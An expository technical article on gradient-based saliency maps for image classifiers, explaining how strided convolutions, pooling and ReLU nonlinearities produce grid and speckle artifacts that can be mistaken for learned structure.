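# Architectural artifacts and learned structure in gradient-based interpretability

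## What a gradient map shows

Gradient-based interpretability methods examine neural networks through the derivatives of their outputs. A neural network is a function built from layers, each of which applies a simple operation to the numbers it receives from the layer before. Many layers contain numbers called weights. These start at random values, and training adjusts them step by step until the network fits a set of examples. An image classifier, the usual subject of these methods, takes pixel values and returns a score for each class, such as "gazelle" or "golf ball". Researchers differentiate one score with respect to every pixel and display the result as an image, hoping that the bright regions show which parts of the picture mattered to the score.

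Some of the structure in a gradient map has nothing to do with training. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reported checkerboard patterns in the gradient wherever it passes back through a downsampling layer, which outputs fewer spatial positions than it receives. Such a pattern is an architectural artifact if the layers determine it and it appears regardless of the training data. Learned structure depends on the weights that training produced from the data. Both kinds can appear in the same map, and looking at the map is seldom enough to tell them apart.

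### The input gradient

The input gradient is the derivative of one output score with respect to each input pixel or feature. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a linear function of two variables, f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose input gradient is (w₁, w₂). If w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −0.5, a small increase in x₁ raises the output by three times as much, and a small increase in x₂ lowers it by half as much. The gradient is the same at every input because the function is linear.

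Deep networks are not linear, so their gradients differ from image to image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified using the gradient anyway with a first-order Taylor approximation. Close to a given image x₀, the class score is roughly f(x₀) + g · (x − x₀), where g is the input gradient at x₀, so the entries of g act like the weights of a linear model. A single backward pass through the network (backpropagation, the chain-rule calculation also used in training) computes all of g. To visualize g, the researchers took absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. The result is a saliency map, an image that shows how much each input pixel matters to an output according to some explanation method.

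They differentiated the raw class score rather than the probability that the network derives from it. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, by Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, shows why this is the better choice. The gradient of the probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches zero or one, so a confident prediction would give an almost blank map.

The raw score can also go flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) is a standard nonlinear operation in image networks. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. Its gradient at x = 2 is zero, even though x is responsible for the whole rise.

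### Methods built on the gradient

Several methods are meant to improve on the plain gradient. One of them, gradient times input, multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the corresponding pixel. For the linear function above at the input (1, 4), it gives 3 and −2, which add up to the output, 1. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that with this multiplication, an edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. Pixels with the value zero are always zero in the map, so if zero encodes black, a black ball on a white background stays dark however much it mattered to the output.

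Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, requires a baseline input, such as an all-black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two. In the ReLU example, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the rest. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. The attributions always add up to the difference in output between input and baseline, a property known as completeness. For a linear function with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients therefore coincides with gradient times input. (Adebayo and colleagues print an extra factor of one half in their version of this result, which completeness rules out.)

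SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of an image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the average beyond about 50 copies.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. At every ReLU, it sets a gradient entry to zero if either that entry or the corresponding forward input to the ReLU is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) proposed the method in *Striving for Simplicity* and stated that it does not compute a true gradient.

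Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, the last one that preserves position in the image. As defined in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), the method averages the gradient of the class score over each channel of that layer, uses the averages as weights in a sum of the channels' activations, and keeps the positive part. The map is as coarse as the layer, which is 14 × 14 in the paper's VGG networks.

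Feature visualization by optimization starts from random noise rather than a photograph and follows the gradient towards an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron or class score. Each step adds some of the gradient to the image, so patterns in the gradient can build up. Olah and colleagues found that fine-grained nonsense patterns dominate the result when the optimization is unconstrained.

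There is no accepted standard for deciding which of these methods is right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that importance has no rigorous definition. They add that a method must produce one importance value per feature from a single prediction, which leaves infinitely many solutions. Researchers narrow the choice with axioms such as completeness. Several sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients, but according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), each of those derivations fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. None of the axioms concerns where a network's sensitivities came from.

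### Spatial frequency and the power spectrum

Many architectural patterns are regular grids or fine speckle, which are naturally described by their spatial frequency, or how often a pattern repeats over a given distance. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of sine waves, each with its own frequency, direction and amplitude. Low frequencies represent broad shading, and high ones represent edges and fine texture. In an image 224 pixels wide, the highest possible frequency is 112 cycles across the image, which occurs when pixels alternate between light and dark. A grid that repeats every 16 pixels completes 14 cycles, and its spectrum usually has further peaks at 28, 42 and so on because grid lines are sharper than a sine wave.

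A map's power spectrum gives the share of its energy at each spatial frequency, where energy is the squared amplitude of the wave at that frequency. Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a strong peak near the highest frequencies stands out.

Published spectra are not always comparable. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) averages over 1,000 images and over all directions at each frequency, then summarizes the curve by the slope of a straight line. A slope near zero indicates a lot of high-frequency content. The paper uses amplitude rather than its square, so the curve is flatter than a power spectrum. Averaging over directions also dilutes the narrow peaks of a grid, so the full two-dimensional spectrum is more informative when the suspected pattern is periodic.

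Taking absolute values first can matter even more. A gradient that alternates between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel has all its power at the highest frequency, but its absolute value is a uniform grey image.

### Insertion and deletion scores

A faithfulness score measures how well a map predicts the change in output when pixels are removed or inserted. The common deletion and insertion scores come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). For deletion, the evaluator removes pixels from most to least important and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. With a good map, the probability drops sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For insertion, the evaluator starts from an image without detail and adds the pixels back in the same order, so a larger area is better. Muzellec and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get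 a single number.

The scores depend on what replaces a missing pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they started with a heavily blurred image, because a classifier can mistake a shape on a blank canvas for an object, such as an oval for a balloon. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion is more trustworthy because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts far from it. Sharp maps tend to score better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, so smoothing a map may change its score for reasons unrelated to noise.

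Sundararajan and colleagues had a more basic worry about tests of this type, that the output may drop because the removed pixels mattered or only because the damaged image no longer resembles anything in the training data. Both scores also compare a map with the output of the network it came from, and one can compute them for an untrained network too. A good score is therefore evidence that the map matches the function, but not that training gave the function its shape.

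### What shapes a map

Woerl and colleagues list six influences on a saliency map:

- the input image, which determines which ReLUs are active and, in some methods, multiplies the gradient directly;
- the architecture, meaning the type, size and order of the layers;
- the initialization, the random weights from which training starts;
- the training run, including the optimizer, the learning rate and the random order of the examples;
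- the data;
- the explanation method.

The last item also includes display choices. For example, Smilkov and colleagues cap the brightest values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise make the rest of the map almost black.

Gradient maps depend heavily on randomness in a network's initial weights and training. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a standard image network, on a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. The copies were about equally accurate, between 87.4% and 89.1%, but the variation between their gradient maps was on average about 70% larger than the signal the maps shared. In a related comparison, giving all the copies the same initial weights raised the ratio of shared signal to variation only from 0.69 to 0.83, so randomness during training also affects the maps.

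This complicates the division into architectural and learned features. A feature of one network's map may depend on its trained weights but reveal little about the data, because another training run would not have produced it. Averaging the maps of many retrained networks reduces that problem but does not reduce architectural artifacts. All 30 copies have the same layers, so a pattern fixed by the layers remains in the average and looks like signal. Woerl and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say it is unclear which architectures one should average over.

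Whether an influence on a gradient map is unwanted depends on the question being asked. A doctor who asks why a particular classifier flagged a tissue sample wants an account of that classifier, including the effects of its random initialization. A researcher who uses the classifier to learn which tissue features predict the course of a disease wants to exclude those effects and the effects of the architecture.

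### True derivatives and claims about learning

Suppose a network's only layer reads every second pixel in a row of four, so that f = w(x₁ + x₃). The input gradient is (w, 0, w, 0), which gives a striped map. Training can change w, but the second and fourth entries will be zero whatever the training data.

The gradient correctly shows that changing x₂ does not change the output. Whenever w is not zero, the output is more sensitive to pixels 1 and 3 than to pixels 2 and 4. The stripes are an artifact only when they are taken as evidence of what the network learned. They do not support the claim that the model learned to attend to pixels 1 and 3, since an untrained network of the same design has them too.

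Architectural artifacts can appear even in attributions that satisfy implementation invariance, the axiom that two networks computing the same function must receive the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues show that gradients satisfy it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives the rationale that attributions might otherwise carry information about details such as architecture. But the axiom only covers networks that compute the same function, and the architecture restricts which functions training can reach. A network that skips every second pixel cannot compute the same function as one that uses them all. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, applied to the four-pixel example, still gives a striped map, (wx₁, 0, wx₃, 0). Woerl and colleagues make the same point about methods that treat the network as a black box.

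Unlike a plain gradient, the output of guided backpropagation is not a derivative, so a pattern in it may not even describe the network's sensitivity.

A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity only to very small changes in a particular image. Smilkov and colleagues shifted an image so slightly that a person could not see the difference. The classifier still labelled it correctly at every point along the way, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply. Each derivative was correct, but it described the network's response only very close to one version of the image. The pixels with the largest derivatives may therefore not be the ones the network is most sensitive to when the changes are large enough to matter.

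A researcher who wants to claim that a gradient map shows more than sensitivity can first predict the pattern that the layers alone would produce, including the effects of aliasing (the mixing of high and low frequencies when a layer samples too coarsely), and then measure whether the map contains it. The researcher can next compare the network with untrained and retrained ones, and can run the weight randomization test, which involves replacing trained weights with random ones and checking whether the map changes. After that, the researcher can change the suspect layers and retrain, or filter the gradient and see what is lost, before deciding how much of the claim the evidence supports.

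## Predicting the grid caused by downsampling

A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights (the kernel) across its input and outputs a weighted sum at each stop. The stride is the distance the kernel moves between stops. With a stride of 2, the layer has half as many outputs as inputs in each direction, so it downsamples. A model's code lists each layer's kernel size and stride, which are enough to predict the period of a grid in the input gradient and roughly how strong the grid is before training.

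### How many weights reach each pixel

Take a row of pixels and a layer with kernel (a, b, c) and stride 2. Its outputs are

yₙ = a·x₂ₙ₋₁ + b·x₂ₙ + c·x₂ₙ₊₁.

The kernel is centred on each even pixel in turn, so an even pixel affects only one output, with weight b. An odd pixel lies between two kernel centres and affects both neighbouring outputs, one with weight c and the other with weight a. If the derivative of the score with respect to every output is 1, the input gradient is b at even pixels and a + c at odd ones.

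*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) gives a recipe for any stride s. The backward pass inserts s − 1 zeros between neighbouring gradients and then applies an ordinary convolution with stride 1. In the example, incoming gradients of (1, 1, 1) become (1, 0, 1, 0, 1), and the convolution places a copy of (a, b, c) around each 1. The copies overlap at the odd pixels. In practice, software skips the multiplications by zero, which doesn't change the result.

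Image generators use this operation, called transposed convolution or deconvolution, in the forward pass to enlarge arrays. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced the checkerboards in many generated images to it. If the stride does not divide the kernel size, some output pixels receive more contributions than others. The checkerboards appeared even in generators with random weights, and they disappeared when the researchers enlarged the array by ordinary resizing and then applied a convolution. Because the backward pass of a convolutional layer is a transposed convolution, the researchers expected the same patterns in the gradients of classifiers.

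Suppose that before training, a, b and c are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². Then b has variance σ² and a + c has variance 2σ², so every other pixel has twice the gradient variance of its neighbours. Adding channels leaves this ratio unchanged, because each one adds σ² at the even pixels and 2σ² at the odd ones. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) derived the general rule that, for layers with random weights, the gradient variance at a position is the weight variance times the sum of the gradient variances at the outputs it affects.

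In two dimensions the counts multiply. With a 3 × 3 kernel and a stride of 2, the four pixels in each 2 × 2 block connect to the outputs through 1, 2, 2 and 4 weights. The pixel with four weights has four times the variance of the pixel with one, or twice the typical magnitude. Larger kernels give a fainter grid. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) lists the layers of VGG-M, an older image classifier that starts with a 7 × 7 kernel and a stride of 2. The counts there are 9, 12, 12 and 16, so the largest variance is less than twice the smallest. If the kernel is smaller than the stride, some pixels have no connection to the outputs.

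This grid is a pattern in the size of the gradient, and it may not be visible in the signed values. When incoming gradients change sign from place to place, the result looks like noise whose size alternates between larger and smaller. The power spectrum of such noise is flat when averaged over random weights. Squaring the gradient before computing the spectrum reveals the grid.

### The link to aliasing

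For a uniform incoming gradient, the grid in the one-dimensional example vanishes when a + c = b. The kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 meets this condition and gives every pixel a gradient of 1/2. A plain average, (1, 1, 1)/3, does not, so the gradient alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 from pixel to pixel. Kinoshita and Kiya (2020) state in *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* that, to avoid the grid at any stride, the kernel must be the convolution of a block of ones, as wide as the stride, with some other kernel. For three weights and a stride of 2, the kernel must have the form (p, p + q, q), which is the same condition as a + c = b.

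The expression a − b + c also describes what the layer does in the forward pass. Suppose the input alternates between 1 at even pixels and −1 at odd ones, the highest frequency a row of pixels can hold. Every output is then b − a − c. If every pixel is 1 instead, the output is also constant, at a + b + c. Later layers therefore receive a constant in both cases, so they cannot distinguish fine stripes from a change in brightness, an effect called aliasing. If a − b + c = 0, the kernel blocks the stripes and this aliasing does not occur.

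The gradient (b, a + c) is the sum of a constant, (a + b + c)/2, and an alternating part of size (b − a − c)/2. The ratio between these two parts equals the ratio between the layer's responses to uniform brightness and to fine stripes. A strong grid in the gradient therefore means that the layer responds strongly to fine stripes.

A filter that blocks only the highest frequency still allows some aliasing. When a layer keeps every second position in both directions, each frequency in its output is a mixture of four frequencies from its input. Preventing aliasing entirely requires a filter that removes everything above half the highest frequency. The kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 still passes about 15% of the amplitude of a wave at three quarters of the highest frequency. In the backward pass, some high-frequency structure therefore remains if the incoming gradient varies from one position to the next.

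In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) worked with networks designed to produce a map of pixel contributions along with each diagnosis. They considered the standard maps unsuitable for clinical use because of severe grids, which they traced to convolutions with a stride of 2. The maps differ from plain gradients, but they come from multiplying the layers' linear operations together, so a strided layer leaves its pattern in them much as it does in a gradient. The grids disappeared when the team filtered out high frequencies before downsampling.

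According to *UNet-AF* (2026), aliasing is the main reason convolutional networks don't shift their output exactly with their input. This also offers a simple way to check a suspected grid. When the photograph is moved by one pixel, structure in the photograph should move with it, whereas a grid from a strided convolution stays where it was.

### Pooling and small kernels

A 1 × 1 convolution with a stride of 2 reads only one pixel in each 2 × 2 block, so the other three get no gradient through it. ResNet34 and ResNet50, two widely used image networks, both contain such layers.

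With a 2 × 2 kernel and a stride of 2, each pixel connects to one output, so the counts are even, but the gradient can still form a grid. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a kernel with 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. The gradient of the summed output repeats these four numbers across the whole image. A map of absolute values would hide this pattern. With random weights, even counts mean no position has a larger gradient on average, but any one kernel is still likely to produce a grid.

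Pooling layers reduce each small window to a single number. Max pooling outputs the largest value in the window and sends the whole gradient back to the pixel that supplied it. Average pooling divides the gradient equally among the pixels in the window. The table compares these layers for a stride of 2 and incoming gradients of 1. Energy is the sum of the squared gradients in a 2 × 2 block, and the last column gives the part due to differences between the four pixels.

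| Layer | Gradients in the block | Energy | Share from differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 convolution, weight 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 75% |
| 2 × 2 convolution, weights 1, 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 4 | 75% |
| 2 × 2 max pooling | 1 at one pixel, 0 at the rest | 1 | 75% |
| 2 × 2 average pooling | 1/4 at each pixel | 1/4 | 0% |
| 3 × 3 average pooling | 1/9, 2/9, 2/9, 4/9 | 25/81 | 19% |
| 3 × 3 convolution, (1, 2, 1)/4 in each direction | 1/4 at each pixel | 1/4 | 0% |

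Max pooling and average pooling over 2 × 2 windows pass back the same total gradient, but max pooling passes back four times the energy, with all of the extra in differences between neighbouring pixels. Muzellec and colleagues measured a corresponding contrast between the two layers in real networks. Average pooling also produces a grid when its windows overlap unevenly, as the 3 × 3 case shows.

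Max pooling produces a perfect grid in the gradient when the same corner of every window has the largest value, and irregular speckle with the same energy when the position of the largest value varies from window to window. Odena and colleagues saw both regular checkerboards and a less organized high-frequency pattern in optimized images, and believed that max pooling caused the second. The architecture determines that one pixel in four receives all of the gradient, but the image and the weights determine which one.

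### Grids from several layers

The period of a grid, in pixels, is the product of the strides from the input up to and including the layer responsible. VGG-16 has five pooling layers of stride 2, so its grids should repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. In an image 224 pixels wide, these periods correspond to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7 cycles. AlexNet begins with a stride of 4, so its finest grid repeats every 4 pixels, though a sharp grid of that period also has a peak at 112 cycles in its frequency spectrum. A pattern that repeats every 3 or 5 pixels would need another explanation in either network. For a gradient with respect to a hidden layer, only the strides after that layer count, and the period is measured in positions in that layer.

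The effects of successive strided layers compound. Suppose the gradient passes back through two layers like the one in the first example, each with three random weights and a stride of 2. After the first layer, the relative variances are 1, 2, 1, 2. After the second, they are 1, 3, 2, 3, repeating every four pixels, so the largest is three times the smallest.

Convolutions with a stride of 1 weaken the grid, because they mix each position with its neighbours. If variances of 1, 2, 1, 2 pass back through a layer with three random weights, each new value is proportional to the sum of three old ones, which gives 5, 4, 5, 4. The grid has reversed, and its relative strength is a third of what it was. Coarse grids fade more slowly. A grid with a period of eight positions keeps about 80% of its strength in the same layer. The clearest fine grid in an input gradient therefore often comes from the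 downsampling layer closest to the input, which has few or no convolutions between it and the input.

Skip connections weaken this smoothing. A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so part of the gradient bypasses the convolutions in the backward pass, and any grid in that part is unchanged. Two of the random convolutions above would reduce a fine grid to a ninth of its strength. If a skip connection bypasses them and contributes equal variance, about 56% remains. In a related result, Luo and colleagues found that skip connections shrink the region of the image that substantially influences a hidden unit.

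Where a residual network downsamples, the skip connection must downsample too, which ResNet34 does with a 1 × 1 convolution. The 3 × 3 convolution in the main path gives relative gradient variances of 1, 2, 2 and 4, while the 1 × 1 convolution contributes only to the first pixel, which has the fewest connections in the main path. Common initialization schemes make the variance of a weight inversely proportional to the number of positions in the kernel, so the 1 × 1 weights start with nine times the variance of the 3 × 3 weights. If the gradients arriving at both layers are equally large, the combined variances are 10, 2, 2 and 4, and the pixel with the lowest variance in the main path has the highest overall. If both paths began with a 1 × 1 convolution of stride 2, three quarters of the positions would have a gradient of exactly zero.

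For a whole network, computing the expected pattern is easier than deriving it by hand. The calculation replaces every weight by its initial variance and every ReLU by a factor of one half, treats non-overlapping max pooling as an average, and passes a 1 back from each output position. The result is approximately proportional to the average squared gradient over many random initializations. Luo and colleagues print a factor of one quarter for the ReLU, but that is the variance of its on-off derivative, and the calculation needs the mean square. The approximation assumes that the gradients are independent of the weights, which is not strictly true in a network with ReLUs. For a single hidden unit, the computed pattern contains the grid but is bell-shaped overall, because pixels near the centre have more paths to the unit than those at the edge.

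### Why optimized images fill with grids

Model inversion searches for an image that reproduces a given set of activations. Like feature visualization, it follows the gradient in small steps. In both methods, the useful part of the gradient changes as shapes emerge in the image, while the grid stays in the same place and builds up. The grid also helps the optimization, because when a − b + c is not zero, fine stripes affect later layers in the same way as a change in brightness, and adding them to the image can raise the activation.

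Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, show such noise in a reconstruction from an untrained ResNet34. They compare it with a reconstruction from an untrained version that downsamples by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. Since both networks are untrained, the data cannot explain the difference. VGG has a similar problem, although its convolutions all have a stride of 1. *Geodesics of learned representations* (2015) used VGG to synthesize image sequences between a photograph and a transformed copy, found obvious aliasing artifacts, and attributed them to max pooling.

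These artifacts can also distort evaluations. Herdt and colleagues (2023) reconstructed photographs of wild animals from the first stage of a ResNet50, then scored each reconstruction by passing it to a second network and comparing the activations with those for the original photograph. With ResNet34 as the second network, unregularized gradient descent scored 0.974 in cosine similarity and StyleGAN2, an image generator, scored 0.954. With VGG19, which downsamples by max pooling instead of strided convolution, gradient descent scored 0.722 and StyleGAN2 scored 0.801. The researchers note that measured quality is relatively higher when both the reconstructed network and the second network use convolutional downsampling. ResNet34 and VGG19 differ in other ways too, but if the second network downsamples the same way as the first, the grid may well not lower the score and may even raise it.

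A common remedy is jitter, which shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each step. In the one-dimensional example, a shift of one pixel reverses the layer's response to fine stripes, so stripes that raise the activation at one step lower it at another. Mahendran and Vedaldi choose each shift at random between 0 and T − 1 pixels, horizontally and vertically. Averaging over such shifts cancels a fixed grid completely if its period divides T. Shifts of 0 or 1 therefore cancel the finest grid but only weaken coarser ones.

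Odena and colleagues tested DeepDream, a method that exaggerates the patterns a network responds to in an image. The artifacts were severe when the network stayed in a fixed position and milder when its position changed at every step. *Feature Visualization* also discusses penalizing high frequencies, which suppresses real edges along with the noise.

A grid in one network's gradients can also produce a grid in another network's output. Some image generators learn from the gradients of a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. When Odena and colleagues gave the discriminator's first layer a stride of 2, the generated images had strong artifacts with a period of two pixels. With an ordinary convolution in that layer, the artifacts were very mild.

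### What training can remove

Training can in principle remove the grid from a strided convolution. With a 3 × 3 kernel, a stride of 2 and a uniform incoming gradient, there is no grid if four quantities are equal: the centre weight, the sum of the weights to its left and right, the sum of those above and below it, and the sum of the four corners. This gives three equations for nine weights. But the usual training objective does not reward a smooth gradient, and natural photographs have so little energy at the highest frequencies that blocking them may do little to reduce the loss. Kinoshita and Kiya argue that an optimizer can hardly ever meet their condition exactly. Odena and colleagues add that avoiding the pattern restricts the filters a layer can use, and that generators often learn kernels that cause checkerboards even when the stride divides the kernel size.

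Grids from different channels could also cancel out in the sum, but those that cancel in one map generally will not cancel in another, because the incoming gradient weights the channels differently for different images and classes.

No choice of weights can fill the gaps in the gradient left by a 1 × 1 convolution with a stride of 2, though another path around the layer may fill them. Max pooling always sends its gradient to one pixel per window. Layers closer to the input can blur either pattern if they learn suitable kernels. The architecture alone therefore determines the possible periods of a grid, but the grid's strength and sign depend partly on the weights. A change in the grid's strength during training may be learned, even though the architecture causes the grid.

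Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, tested whether trained networks prevent aliasing. They compared the frequencies before and after each of the seven downsampling operations in a ResNet34 with 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet. They counted a frequency as aliased if a component from outside the range that downsampling preserves contributed more than one tenth of the largest value in the downsampled signal. Roughly half of all frequency components were aliased. In most of these, several original frequencies had mixed together, which makes it hard to recover any one of them. The exact share depends on the threshold, but the network had clearly not learned to filter out high frequencies before downsampling.

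Aliasing did not seem to hurt the network's predictions, since the aliased share was almost identical for correctly and incorrectly classified images. Ribeiro and Schön also trained networks to identify the frequency of a wave pattern from 400 possibilities, a task that should suffer badly if aliasing destroys information. A ResNet20 reached 99.2% accuracy even though more than half of its intermediate frequency components were aliased. With noisier patterns, extra channels improved accuracy, but extra depth did not. The researchers suggest that channels carry overlapping information, which lets later layers separate frequencies that are indistinguishable within one channel. If so, a classifier can perform well without suppressing aliasing, and good accuracy is no reason to expect a gradient free of grids. The researchers did not analyse untrained networks, so training may have reduced the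 aliasing somewhat.

Aliasing may harm other tasks more than classification. *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found that the average accuracy of networks that label every pixel gradually fell as aliasing in their feature maps increased. Segmentation depends on exact positions far more than classification does, so the results are compatible. The correlation does not prove that aliasing caused the errors, since images with a lot of fine detail are probably harder to segment anyway. If aliasing did cause them, training would push segmentation networks towards kernels that suppress high frequencies, and their gradient grids could weaken more than those of a classifier with the same layers.

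## Predicting the noise caused by nonsmooth operations

ReLU and max pooling are nonsmooth operations, meaning that their derivatives jump. These jumps can produce speckle in a gradient map. Unlike a grid, speckle has no period to calculate from the strides, so the list of layers supports only weaker predictions about which networks are likely to have noisy maps and how the noise should change with the input or the activation function.

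### Why the gradient jumps

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called its pre-activation. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs it; otherwise it outputs zero. The network is linear as long as the same units stay active, so it is piecewise linear overall, and its input space divides into regions within which the gradient is constant. At a boundary between regions, some unit's pre-activation is zero. Crossing the boundary switches that unit on or off, so the gradient gains or loses the contribution of every path through that unit. The network's output does not jump, because the unit outputs zero at the boundary.

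For two pixels with values x₁ and x₂, the gradient of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) jumps when x₂ passes x₁. If x₁ = 0.500, raising x₂ from 0.499 to 0.501, about half of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, raises the output from 0.500 to 0.502 but changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (−1, 2). Judged by the gradient, the second pixel goes from irrelevant to most important, and the first pixel's effect changes sign. With a factor of 1 instead of 2, the function is max(x₁, x₂), so the gradient of max pooling also jumps whenever a different pixel becomes the largest.

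Those jumps occur between two versions of an image, but speckle can also arise within a single map because a convolutional layer applies the same kernel at every position. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.51, and a layer subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The pre-activations are 0.01, −0.01, 0.02 and −0.01, so only the first and third units are active. If the score is the sum of the units' outputs, its gradient is (−1, 1, −1, 1, 0). The row is almost uniform, yet its gradient entries are as large as those at a sharp edge between black and white.

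### How the jumps grow with depth

Each layer adds its own boundaries and can multiply the number of regions, but Hanin and Rolnick (2019) showed in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that such growth is not typical. They describe a network of 3n + 4 units that computes a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth, most of which vanish when a little random noise is added to the network's weights. For networks with random weights, they proved that the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the total number of units, far below the exponential maximum.

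They then trained small fully connected networks on handwritten digits. The number of regions along a line began close to the number of units, dipped slightly early in training and then recovered. Training moves the boundaries but seems to change their number very little, so the number of jumps depends mostly on the architecture. VGG-16 applies ReLU about 13.5 million times to an image 224 pixels wide. If its number of regions along a line is also roughly proportional to its number of units, even an invisible change to a photograph crosses many boundaries.

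The effect of the jumps on the gradient compounds with depth. The gradient is a sum over all paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights only if every unit along it is active. A unit that switches off removes all the paths through it, and a longer path has more units that can switch off.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied this effect in networks with random weights. They first computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, in networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer. With one hidden layer, nearby inputs had similar gradients. As the input increases, units switch on one after another and each adds its own random weight, so the gradient follows a random walk. With 24 layers, the gradients resembled white noise, in which the value at one input gives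 no information about the value at the next. The gradients of a 50-layer residual network fell between the two.

Balduzzi and colleagues also calculated how quickly the correlation falls with depth. When the weights are random and independent, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the gradients at two inputs is the share of one input's active paths that are also active for the other. They assume that each unit is active for half of all inputs, and for both inputs in a quarter of pairs. At each layer, half the units active for one input are then also active for the other, so the correlation after L layers is 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 after ten.

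In a residual network, the skip connection is always active. In each block, it contributes 1 to the covariance and the ReLU branch contributes 1/2, while the total variance is 2. The correlation after L blocks is therefore (3/4)ᴸ, or about 0.06 after ten blocks. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit to mean zero and variance one over a batch of examples, slows the decline in residual networks to roughly 1/√L. The researchers calculate that the correlation after 100 layers is then 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also multiplies the output of each ReLU branch by 0.1 before adding it to the skip connection.

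The assumption behind these formulas fits unrelated inputs better than neighbouring ones, which share more active units. If two almost identical images share 99% of their active units in every layer, the same calculation gives 0.99ᴸ, or 0.90 after ten layers and 0.61 after 50. Even on average, the assumption holds only with batch normalization. Without it, many units deep in a plain network are either always on or always off, and the gradients are more alike than the formula predicts.

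This work may not apply directly to gradient maps of trained networks. The researchers analyzed networks at initialization and expected shattering to decrease during training. They confirmed the trend from their analysis on photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, but those networks were also untrained. They also compared gradients for different inputs, whereas speckle is variation between the pixels of one map.

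### From sharp transitions to high frequencies

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, examined the frequencies within each map. Their main measure, the expected frequency, is

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

where ω is spatial frequency and S is the map's power spectrum, averaged over directions and scaled to a total of 1. If 90% of a map's energy is at 10 cycles per image and the rest is at 100, its expected frequency is 19 cycles. Before computing the spectrum, the researchers replace each gradient value by its rank, so that a few extreme pixels cannot dominate. They average over 1,000 images. The measure does not distinguish speckle from a fine grid, because both raise it. (The paper also defines an explanation gap, the change in expected frequency when an explanation method smooths a map.)

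Stated informally, the theorem links two kinds of frequency: how abruptly the network's output changes as pixel values change, and how quickly the gradient varies across the image. It implies that, for images in which neighbouring pixels are similar, a function with more high-frequency content of the first kind has a gradient with more of the second.

The proof treats the trained network as a kernel method, which scores an image by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. For ReLU networks, the similarity function resembles exp(−|x − x′|), which has a sharp peak where the two images match. Along a row of pixels, the brightness of the explained image may cross that of a training image. The slope of the similarity function jumps from positive to negative at that crossing, so the gradient jumps there too. The power of a jump falls only with the square of the frequency, so a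 lot of high-frequency content remains. A similarity function with a rounded peak would produce a smooth change, whose power falls much faster.

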